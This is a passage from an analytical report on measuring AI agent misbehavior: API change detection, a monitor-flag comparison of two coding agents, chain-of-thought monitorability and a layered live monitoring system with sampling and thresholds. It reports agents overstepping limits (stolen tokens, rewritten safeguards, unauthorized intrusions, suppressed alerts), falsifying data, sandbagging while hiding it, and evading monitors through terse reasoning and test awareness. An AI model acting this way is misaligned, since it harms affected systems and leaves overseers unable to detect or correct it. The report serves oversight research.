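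This hack could have improved one of the measures Cursor reports. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the company found that edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Suppose a model edits code on 100 tasks, 80 easy and 20 hard, and its edits persist 90% of the time on the easy tasks and 40% on the hard ones. If it asks questions on all the hard tasks instead of editing, the overall share of edits that persist rises from 80% to 90%, although the model has done less work. There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's result, but the share of edits that persist needs to be reported with the share of tasks that end in an edit.

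Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because users who want to get something done will object. That holds for faults that users notice and dislike, but not for calculator hacking or GPT-4o's flattery.

Retraining can also change a model's behavior in ways that appear only under some settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and tested them for self-interested behavior, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. One model, which reasons before answering, became steadily worse as the harmful share grew when its reasoning was turned off. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice,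 even though three-quarters of its training data was harmful.

Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in small models and did not measure reward hacking. Still, his result suggests that developers should test at every reasoning setting users can choose, since the rate could jump when an operator shortens the reasoning to save money. A single score averaged over a broader set of tests also did not show the drift, because only some behaviors had changed.

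### How outsiders can detect a changed model

Customers often do not know when a developer has changed a model's weights or system prompt. In a study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

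One reason is that a model name can be an alias, which the provider may point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to. None let an outsider verify that the model behind a name was the one described in its safety report. Even a fixed version can behave differently if the provider changes its safety classifiers, its system prompt or how it routes requests.

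Customers can test for changes themselves. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the team compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods. The test based each endpoint's limit on its own past variation, as a control chart does, but set it at 12 standard deviations instead of three.

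The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions but would not share details, and two did not answer. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities these checks need.

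In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this restriction by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears. They first draw 50 responses to each of five such prompts, then three more to each every day. They measure the distance between the old and new shares of each token on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance is about 0.25 for an unchanged model with evenly tied tokens, and 0.5 if every tie breaks.

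In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one. After a change, the customer may have to search for new tied prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model and compares the embeddings of the responses. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the API with an authentic copy that the tester runs locally.

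A positive result shows only that something has changed. The cause could be new training, a compressed copy of the model, or a fault in the provider's servers. Anthropic had server faults in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. None of these tests measures whether the model hacks more often, but they are cheap enough to run every hour, and a customer can rerun its slower behavioral tests after a positive result.

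*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers automatically block an update until it passes their own tests. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime.

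## GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol: comparing coding agents when detection changes too

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of coding work. It also reports that Astra's misbehavior was harder to detect in separate tests. The two results are hard to interpret together because the flags came from a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought, so a model could draw fewer flags by behaving better or by writing less about what it was doing.

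### The comparison on internal coding tasks

OpenAI applied deployment simulation, the method it had tried on ChatGPT, to its own employees' work with Codex. It selected past tasks whose conversation and files it could restore and in which the original agent had called at least one tool. Both models carried out the final turn of 54,218 such tasks. A coding agent's turn can include many commands as well as a closing message. Each model ran in the production version of Codex with its own system prompt. The monitor then gave each run a category of misbehavior and a severity from 0 to 4.

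Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 means acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned severity 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. Most misbehavior is much milder, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily.

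| Result on the 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | −53% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −30% |
| Tasks where the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% | 3.4 times as many |

The gap at severity 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio formula used earlier for word counts gives a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the fall. Both models worked on the same tasks, so a paired test is also possible. Its z-score would be at least about 3.8, regardless of how many tasks had flags for both models.

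The flags cover more than reward hacking, so the 53% figure is not a fall in the hacking rate. In one severity 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the user wanted to deploy an unreviewed branch, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that allowed deployments only from the main branch. In both cases, Astra was trying to do what the user wanted but went beyond what the user had authorized. OpenAI reports that reward hacking was among the categories that became less common at severity 1 or 2, and that searching for credentials became more common. It treats the simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users send different requests.

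### How OpenAI simulates a coding agent's tools

Unlike a chat model, which needs only the conversation to write its next reply, a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and queries services, and each result affects its next step. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of sensitive data, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model supply the tool results.

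Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build and starts by running the tests. The simulator can run them in an isolated copy of the code from the time of the original session and return the real output. If the agent then requests logs from an outside service, the simulator can check whether the original agent made the same request and, if so, return the same response, including any error. Reproducing errors matters because models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. If the original agent made no such request, the simulator can search a database of tool responses from other sessions or query a read-only version of the service.

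To test the realism, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the start of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the endings apart. If the judge can tell them apart in a share d of pairs and guesses in the rest, it picks the simulated ending in a share

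(1 − d) / 2

of pairs. The two results correspond to a d of about 77% and 1%.

For Astra, the judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, which gives a d of about 15%. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, so the simulator did not necessarily get worse. The original sessions also came from several models, so the judge may sometimes have detected a difference in style instead of a fake tool result.

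A score near 50% is weak evidence if the judge is unskilled. The null test that exposed the flaws in the ChatGPT simulation is a more direct check. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks and found rates close to the real ones in each category. However, the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different route, and serious misbehavior often involves such a departure. For example, if no earlier agent had searched a service's settings for a token, the simulator would have to make up what the new model finds there.

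### Could Astra have recognized the simulation?

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

The bound used earlier for the impossible coding tasks leads to the same conclusion. Even if Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, its 34 flags would scale up to only about 38 on the full set, about half of Sol's 73. Recognition could explain the whole gap only if Astra recognized the simulation in at least 53% of tasks, usually without saying so in writing, and behaved well every time.

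That seems unlikely for tasks that begin with a real employee's conversation, but the judge's results can't rule it out. A more capable model may detect signs that Sol misses, and Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

### What half as many flags can mean

In an invented example, an old model draws 100 flags from a monitor that catches 80% of its misbehavior. A new model draws 50 flags, but the monitor catches only 40% of its misbehavior. If there are no false flags, the correction formula from the first section reduces to dividing the flags by the sensitivity:

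100 / 0.8 = 125 and 50 / 0.4 = 125

Each model misbehaved 125 times. If the monitor had caught 80% of the new model's cases, as it did with the old model, the 50 flags would imply about 63 cases, and the improvement would be real.

By the same calculation, Astra's 34 flags and Sol's 73 would reflect equal numbers of severe cases if the monitor's sensitivity were 47% as high for Astra as for Sol, for example 37% instead of 80%. Because the counts are small, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 56% would be enough to make the data consistent with equal true rates. A drop of that size would also account for the entire fall at severity 1 or 2.

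The rate of false flags may differ between the models too. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that a monitor wrongly flagged Sol more often than Astra, because Sol's reasoning described hacks that it had tried and then undone. If this also happens on employees' tasks, more of Sol's flags are false and Astra's advantage is smaller than it looks. But if false flags are equally common for both models, the improvement is larger than it looks. For example, if each model had 20 false flags, the real cases would have fallen from 53 to 14, or by 74%.

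Reading all 107 flagged runs would show how many involved real reward hacking. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged runs but does not state, in its account of the comparison, how many of the 107 a person confirmed.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI tested monitorability by giving a monitor three views of the same runs: only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It summarizes the results with g-mean², which in its simplest form is the product of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99 scores about 0.40, and so does one with the two values reversed. A lower score can therefore mean more missed cases or more false flags, and the score can't be used directly in the correction formula.

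When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitors do, but better when it saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out or plays down the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer reasoning, but remained in some tests.

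When Sol worked around a constraint in the impossible coding tasks, its reasoning tended to describe the workaround as a bypass, while Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, but it leaves less evidence for a monitor that looks for stated intent to hack.

Astra's reasoning is shorter, perhaps partly because the model needs less of it. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. In results published by OpenAI, Astra succeeded half the time on problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

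Astra can also control its written reasoning more reliably than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked models to follow unusual rules in their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

In a more worrying test, OpenAI told the models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

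These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide something, but employees using Codex rarely give it such instructions. In a milder and more relevant experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack an off-limits service and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all for some of its successful attacks. A monitor that also saw its actions still caught every attack.

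This last result is reassuring for severity 3. Deleting data or disabling a monitor leaves evidence in the commands, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive acts from the commands alone. Sensitivity to such acts is therefore unlikely to have fallen by more than half, provided that the monitor in the comparison used the actions as well as the reasoning. OpenAI describes the labels as judgments of the chain of thought, so it is unclear how much the actions influenced them.

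The 30% fall in milder flags is weaker evidence of better behavior. For instance, it is hard to judge whether a model has overstated its confidence if we don't know what it believed.

### How training can weaken detection

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating made it cheat less often, but made the remaining cheating almost undetectable to a monitor that read only the reasoning. It advised developers against training on the chain of thought this way. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. But Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

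More recent work suggests that detection can be poor even when training doesn't penalize the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained open models on rewards designed to favor the wrong behavior. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as the user had stated it, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking runs on average. That figure doesn't apply to Astra, because the rewards were deliberately wrong, but the result shows that a model can learn a hack without learning to describe it in its reasoning.

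The system prompt can affect detection too. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) added irrelevant details to prompts and tested whether a monitor could detect that the details had changed the model's answer. In one setting, adding an ordinary instruction to focus on relevant factors cut detection from 16% to 5%, although the details still influenced the answers. In OpenAI's comparison, Sol and Astra each ran with its own system prompt, so a difference in wording could have changed how much of their misbehavior was visible.

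### The case that Astra improved, and the critics' reply

OpenAI's stronger evidence comes from tests in which the failure is an action, so a grader should be able to identify it without an admission in the model's reasoning. The first three rows of the table give results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking problems with a second, off-limits target | Attacking the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
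| Work tasks after a safety reviewer blocks a command | Retrying the command or evading the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Work tasks with an access warning | Working around the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Computer and browser tasks | Harm such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | Harm such as an unauthorized purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The hacking problems come from ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack skills. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI designed the off-limits target, or honeypot, after that incident. The company says it did not build training tasks to match the honeypot test, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. It wrote the tests with blocked commands and access warnings after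 Astra had finished training, so good results on those later tests are some evidence that what Astra learned generalizes.

Critics reply that Astra may have learned to cheat only where it predicts it won't be caught. If training penalizes the cheating that graders catch, a model can improve its score this way or by working honestly, and tests with obvious traps would show an improvement in both cases. The critics point out that misbehavior vanished on the test most like the Hugging Face incident but only halved in the simulation of ordinary work. They consider this pattern more typical of fixes for particular problems than of a change in the model's goals.

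Evaluation awareness makes the critics' objection harder to answer. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra also mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. OpenAI reports Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates are not substantial evidence either way.

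The UK AI Security Institute still found serious misbehavior when it simulated hard cyber tasks with internet access left on. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they included an explicit restriction. The card gives no rate for Sol on this test, so the result does not show which model is worse.

Astra may recognize a planted test, but its failures there are visible in its actions. The Codex simulation is more realistic, but its flags depend more on what Astra writes. The agreement between the two methods despite their different weaknesses makes it probable that Astra overreaches less often than Sol in ordinary coding work, though the true reduction could be well below 53%. Neither method tests how Astra behaves when it is confident that nobody will notice, which is the critics' main concern. Six days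 after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The easiest check would be to grade the same runs again with the reasoning removed. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, so this grader would probably catch a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's. If Astra still had half as many flags as Sol, missing reasoning could not explain the gap. This check would work for stolen credentials and deleted files, but not for sandbagging, because deliberate and honest failures can look the same from the actions alone.

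OpenAI could also measure the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model. It already has a test in which it instructs models to sabotage copies of its services during a normal coding task and to hide the sabotage. Software records whether the sabotage succeeded, so the true cases are known, and the monitor's sensitivity is the share of them that it flags. But unprompted overreach may be easier or harder to spot than sabotage done on instruction.

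A closer match would use the Codex runs themselves. OpenAI could list every run in which a model read a credential the user had not mentioned, have people decide which cases were improper, and count how many of those the monitor had flagged.

Reviewers could also check runs the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's severe cases. If Astra misbehaves as often as Sol, the monitor missed about 57 severe cases among Astra's runs. If the monitor also catches 80% of Astra's severe cases, it missed eight or nine. In a random sample of 5,000 unflagged Astra runs, reviewers would expect to find about five severe cases if the models misbehave equally often, and fewer than one if the monitor works equally well on both. Reviewers would have to examine the commands and changed files, because if they read only the reasoning, they would miss the same cases as the monitor.

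Two monitors that rely on different evidence can reduce this work. Suppose one reads only the reasoning and correctly flags 20 runs, the other reads only the actions and correctly flags 25, and both flag 10 of the same runs. The action monitor caught 10 of the reasoning monitor's 20 cases, which suggests that its sensitivity is 50% and that its 25 cases are about half of a total of 50. This estimate assumes that the monitors miss cases independently. If the same obvious cases tend to trigger both, the true total is higher.

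The problem could grow with each release if the monitor's sensitivity isn't measured. If three successive models each misbehaved severely 125 times, and the monitor caught 80%, then 40%, then 20% of those cases, it would raise 100, 50 and 25 flags. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, which the card does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

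## OpenAI's live monitoring of agents: sampling, human review and thresholds

To measure a monitor's sensitivity, a developer has to look for misbehavior in activity the monitor did not flag. OpenAI does this routinely in part of the system it uses to watch its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a series of automated checks that ends with a human responder. The system's main purpose is to stop harm quickly. OpenAI can also use its alerts to measure how often agents misbehave, but only if it knows how many alerts are false and how many cases of misbehavior raise no alert.

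### From activations to a human responder

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The first check, Layer 0, uses probes, which are small classifiers that look for activation patterns that tend to accompany misbehavior. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the sum exceeds a threshold. This takes little computing power because the model produces the activations anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, a news report on the post, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much misbehavior as possible, even if that means false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer.

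Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigator agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. The investigator can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that someone may need to stop, and another for behavior worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

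For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically.

Internal Codex traffic and the reinforcement learning runs of OpenAI's most advanced models skip Layer 0. Layer 1 checks all of this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit attributes the exception to "the sensitivity of the probes" without explaining further. Perhaps the probes would flag so much of this activity that screening it would save little work.

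False alarms limit how often the system can alert people. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the same post, explains that only alerts from training the most advanced models can reach a responder at any hour. Other alerts reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off round-the-clock alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

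OpenAI runs a version of the system on some outside customers' use of its most capable models. This version can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Without that review, OpenAI could count the alerts but would not know how many were correct.

### What the random 5% can show

Diario TI reports that OpenAI samples unflagged activity because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. The same sample can help estimate how many cases the probes miss. In the invented example below, an agent takes 1,000,000 turns, and reviewers read every flagged turn and 5% of the others.

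| | Turns | Reviewed | Confirmed hacks | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 49,500 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,500 | 306 | 420 |

Reviewers saw one in 20 of the unflagged turns, so each of the six hacks they found there stands for about 20. The estimated total is 420, or 42 per 100,000 turns, and the probes caught 300 of them, which is a sensitivity of about 71%. With F confirmed hacks among the flagged turns, U in the random sample and a sampled share f, the formula is

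sensitivity = F / (F + U/f)

The estimate is rough because it depends on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to between 44 and 261 missed hacks and a probe sensitivity between 53% and 87%. Reviewing 20% of the unflagged turns would find about 24 missed hacks and narrow the sensitivity range to between 63% and 80%, but it would require reading another 148,500 turns. If several of the six hacks came from one session, these ranges are too narrow.

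Reviewing every flagged turn and a sample of the rest is still more efficient than reading turns at random. The standard error of the estimated total is about 48 hacks here, compared with about 81 for 59,500 turns drawn at random from the whole million.

A review of the flagged cases alone, however careful, would show that 300 of the 10,000 flags (3%) were correct, but not how many hacks the probes missed. The counts would be the same if the probes had missed no hacks, or if they had missed 3,000 and had a sensitivity of 9%. A probe that stops recognizing subtle hacks may even appear to improve, since it raises fewer flags and a larger share of them may be correct.

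OpenAI has found serious incidents by searching past activity. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI discovered the access on August 11 while analyzing its models' activity.

The random sample can also reveal a new kind of hack that the probes never flag, provided the hack happens often enough. If it occurs k times, the chance that at least one occurrence enters the sample is

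1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that sampling selects at least one occurrence for review reaches 95% at 59 occurrences. A serious act that happens only once and that the probes miss has a 95% chance of escaping review.

Another weakness is that the Layer 1 model is the first reviewer of the sampled activity in OpenAI's system, and a subtle hack may be hard for both the probes and that model to recognize. Suppose Layer 1 recognizes 90% of the hacks that the probes flagged, but only 45% of those they missed. There would then be about 333 real hacks behind the 300 confirmed ones, and the estimate of missed hacks would rise from 120 to 267. The probes' sensitivity would be 56%, rather than the apparent 71%.

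Testing the monitors on transcripts that contain known misbehavior is more practical than having people check Layer 1's work by reading unflagged turns. Hacks are so rare among those turns that a person who read 1,000 of them would usually find none. OpenAI says its evaluations of the system include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. These are also the main ways to find Layer 1's misses in Codex traffic and advanced training runs, where there is no Layer 0.

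OpenAI also uses a method called LASER, introduced on its alignment research blog, to pick out conversations likely to be valuable for evaluating safety. Another post on the blog describes using reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a response did not help them, including signs that the users themselves did not notice. Both methods should find more failures per conversation than random sampling, but a team cannot turn those failures into a rate unless it knows how likely each conversation was to be chosen. The second method also has few reactions to study when an agent works for hours without a user.

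### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more hacks and creates more false alarms. The best setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Let π be the probability that a turn contains a hack, Cₘ the cost of missing it and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Reviewing the turn is worthwhile if π · Cₘ is greater than (1 − π) · C_f, which means

π > C_f / (C_f + Cₘ)

If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss does as much damage as 2,000 wasted minutes, the break-even probability is 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. A monitor's score may not be a true probability, so a team should check what share of turns reviewers confirm at each score. The next table continues the invented example with four thresholds, from strict to lenient.

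| Turns flagged | Hacks caught | Hacks missed | Share of the added flags that are hacks | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 270 | 15% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 230 | 190 | 4% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 300 | 120 | 1% | 1,667 hours |
| 30,000 | 350 | 70 | 0.25% | 5,000 hours |

The team should flag 10,000 turns if the break-even probability is 0.5%. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 is worth the effort because 1% of the 7,000 added flags are hacks. If the team went on to 30,000, only 0.25% of the added flags would be hacks, which is below the break-even probability. If a miss were only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability would be almost 5%, and the team should flag 1,000 turns.

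The best threshold may produce more flags than reviewers have time to read. A team with 500 hours can read 3,000 flags. To stop as many hacks as possible, it should read the 3,000 with the highest scores. If it only wants to estimate a rate, it can keep the lower threshold and read a random 3,000 of the 10,000 flags. It can then multiply the number of hacks it finds, about 90, by 10,000/3,000 to estimate the total among the flags.

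Placing models between the probes and the human reviewers reduces the reviewers' work. A false alarm in Layer 0 uses only some computing time, so OpenAI can set a lenient threshold there, while an alert that wakes someone at night needs a stricter one. But each layer can miss some real hacks. If the probes catch 71% of hacks, and Layers 1 and 2 each pass on 90% of the hacks they receive, only about 58% of all hacks are still flagged after Layer 2.

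OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of a study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. It also reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the alarms were correct. In logs where hacks were a tenth as common, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

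Even automated review can be expensive. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which produced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 analyzing them with AI. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI's search through its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day. Computing costs this high also limit how low a developer can set the early thresholds.

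Different kinds of misbehavior need different thresholds. Missing an agent that is breaking into another company's systems is far worse than missing one that overstates how much of a task it has finished. A developer can accept many false alarms about break-ins and still use a strict threshold for overstatement, as long as it measures each monitor's sensitivity separately.

### When human reviewers disagree

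All these calculations treat a reviewer's decision as correct. NDTV Profit and Diario TI do not report how often OpenAI's reviewers agree, but a developer can measure agreement by having two people independently label the same turns.

Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged turns in the example. Both label 20 as hacks, the first labels another 15, and the second a different 10. They agree on 975 turns, or 97.5%, which sounds excellent. But most of the turns are obviously innocent, so the reviewers would agree on about 93.7% even if each had chosen the same number of hacks at random. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that allows for this:

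κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is about 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers agree on only 20 of the 45 turns that at least one of them considers a hack. At the same proportions, 10,000 flagged turns would yield 200 confirmed hacks if both reviewers had to agree and 450 if one was enough. A team that changed this rule between two models could more than double the measured rate.

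Mistakes in the random sample matter even more, because each confirmed case there counts 20 times. A reviewer who wrongly confirms one in 10,000 turns that contain no hack would produce about five false cases among the 49,500 sampled turns. Five of the six hacks found there could therefore be false, and removing them would lower the estimate of missed hacks from 120 to 20. Having a second person reread only the confirmed cases would take little time and catch many of these errors, but it would not recover hacks that the first reviewer overlooked.

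Reviewers should not know which turns the monitor flagged, since they may be quicker to see a hack in a flagged turn. The team can mix flagged and random turns before handing them out. It should also have reviewers record their reasons, so a third person can settle disagreements and improve the written instructions.

Many disagreements between reviewers will be about what the agent had permission to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on October 3, 2026, an agent suppressed security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to them. One reviewer might call this misbehavior and another an honest misunderstanding. NIST's definition depends on whether an action violated the designer's intent, so the agent's understanding would not matter. A developer could record the violation and its apparent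 reason as separate labels.

Human reviewers can also repeat a mistake made by the automated layers, especially if they start with an investigator's report. When OpenAI reviewed an unauthorized internet connection made by an agent in September, it found that some alerts had been misinterpreted. According to Mediafax, because an agent had failed to get the information it was looking for, it was assumed not to have reached the outside service, even though it had. Checking a sample of reports against the network logs would reveal this kind of error.

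### Revising thresholds after a new model or a new hack

A threshold that worked for one model may not work for the next. The activations of two models generally have different meanings, so a developer usually has to train new probes for each model. Newer models such as Astra may also leave less evidence in the chain of thought for a monitor to find. The developer therefore needs to label a random sample of the new model's activity before it can interpret the number of alerts.

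It should also run the revised monitor on stored cases, both hacks and innocent turns, to see what the change improved and what it made worse. Stored cases help find regressions, but they overstate sensitivity because earlier monitors found most of them. In the invented example, the probes flagged 300 of the 306 confirmed hacks, and the other six came from the random sample. Testing the same probes on those 306 cases would show them catching 98%, although their estimated sensitivity is 71%. Counting each of the six randomly sampled cases 20 times corrects this.

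The developer should number each version of the monitor and record its model, instructions, context and threshold, because changing any of these can change the results. Diario TI reports that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than those using two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from optimizing the monitor's instructions for Sol.

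Counts from different versions should never be compared directly. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI system examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them prompted by deliberate tests. Even with only 20 million sessions, that is about 5 alerts per 100,000. In the later comparison of coding agents, OpenAI's monitor gave severity 3 flags to 135 of every 100,000 of Sol's tasks. This rate is about 27 times as high, but the model, the monitor and the selection of tasks had all changed, and the severity ratings may have too.

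The developer can keep the series comparable by running the old and new versions of the monitor on the same activity for a few weeks. Any difference between their counts is then due to the change of monitor. If the developer checks the results continually during this period, it also needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

A developer needs a written definition of a new kind of hack before it can count cases. It can then relabel old random samples using that definition to find out when the hack began and how common it was. If the developer had kept only flagged cases, it could not trace a hack that the old monitor did not flag. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when audits expose a gap in the company's fixed tests, the company validates the findings and builds new tests from them. Developers can use such tests to compare models on the new hack, while the random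 samples show how often it occurs in practice.

A fall in alerts can also mean that less activity reached the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested OpenAI's earlier system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. The October 3 incident, in which an agent suppressed alerts, could also have reduced the count without any improvement in behavior. The developer should record how many turns each layer examined and calculate rates from that number.

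Safeguards that block an agent also affect the count. OpenAI notes that they limit what it can learn about how a model would have behaved without them. If the system pauses an agent after its first unauthorized act, the agent cannot commit a second, so counting every act makes a closely guarded model look better than an unguarded one. Measuring the share of sessions with at least one unauthorized act would reduce this problem.

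### The July replay and the September alert

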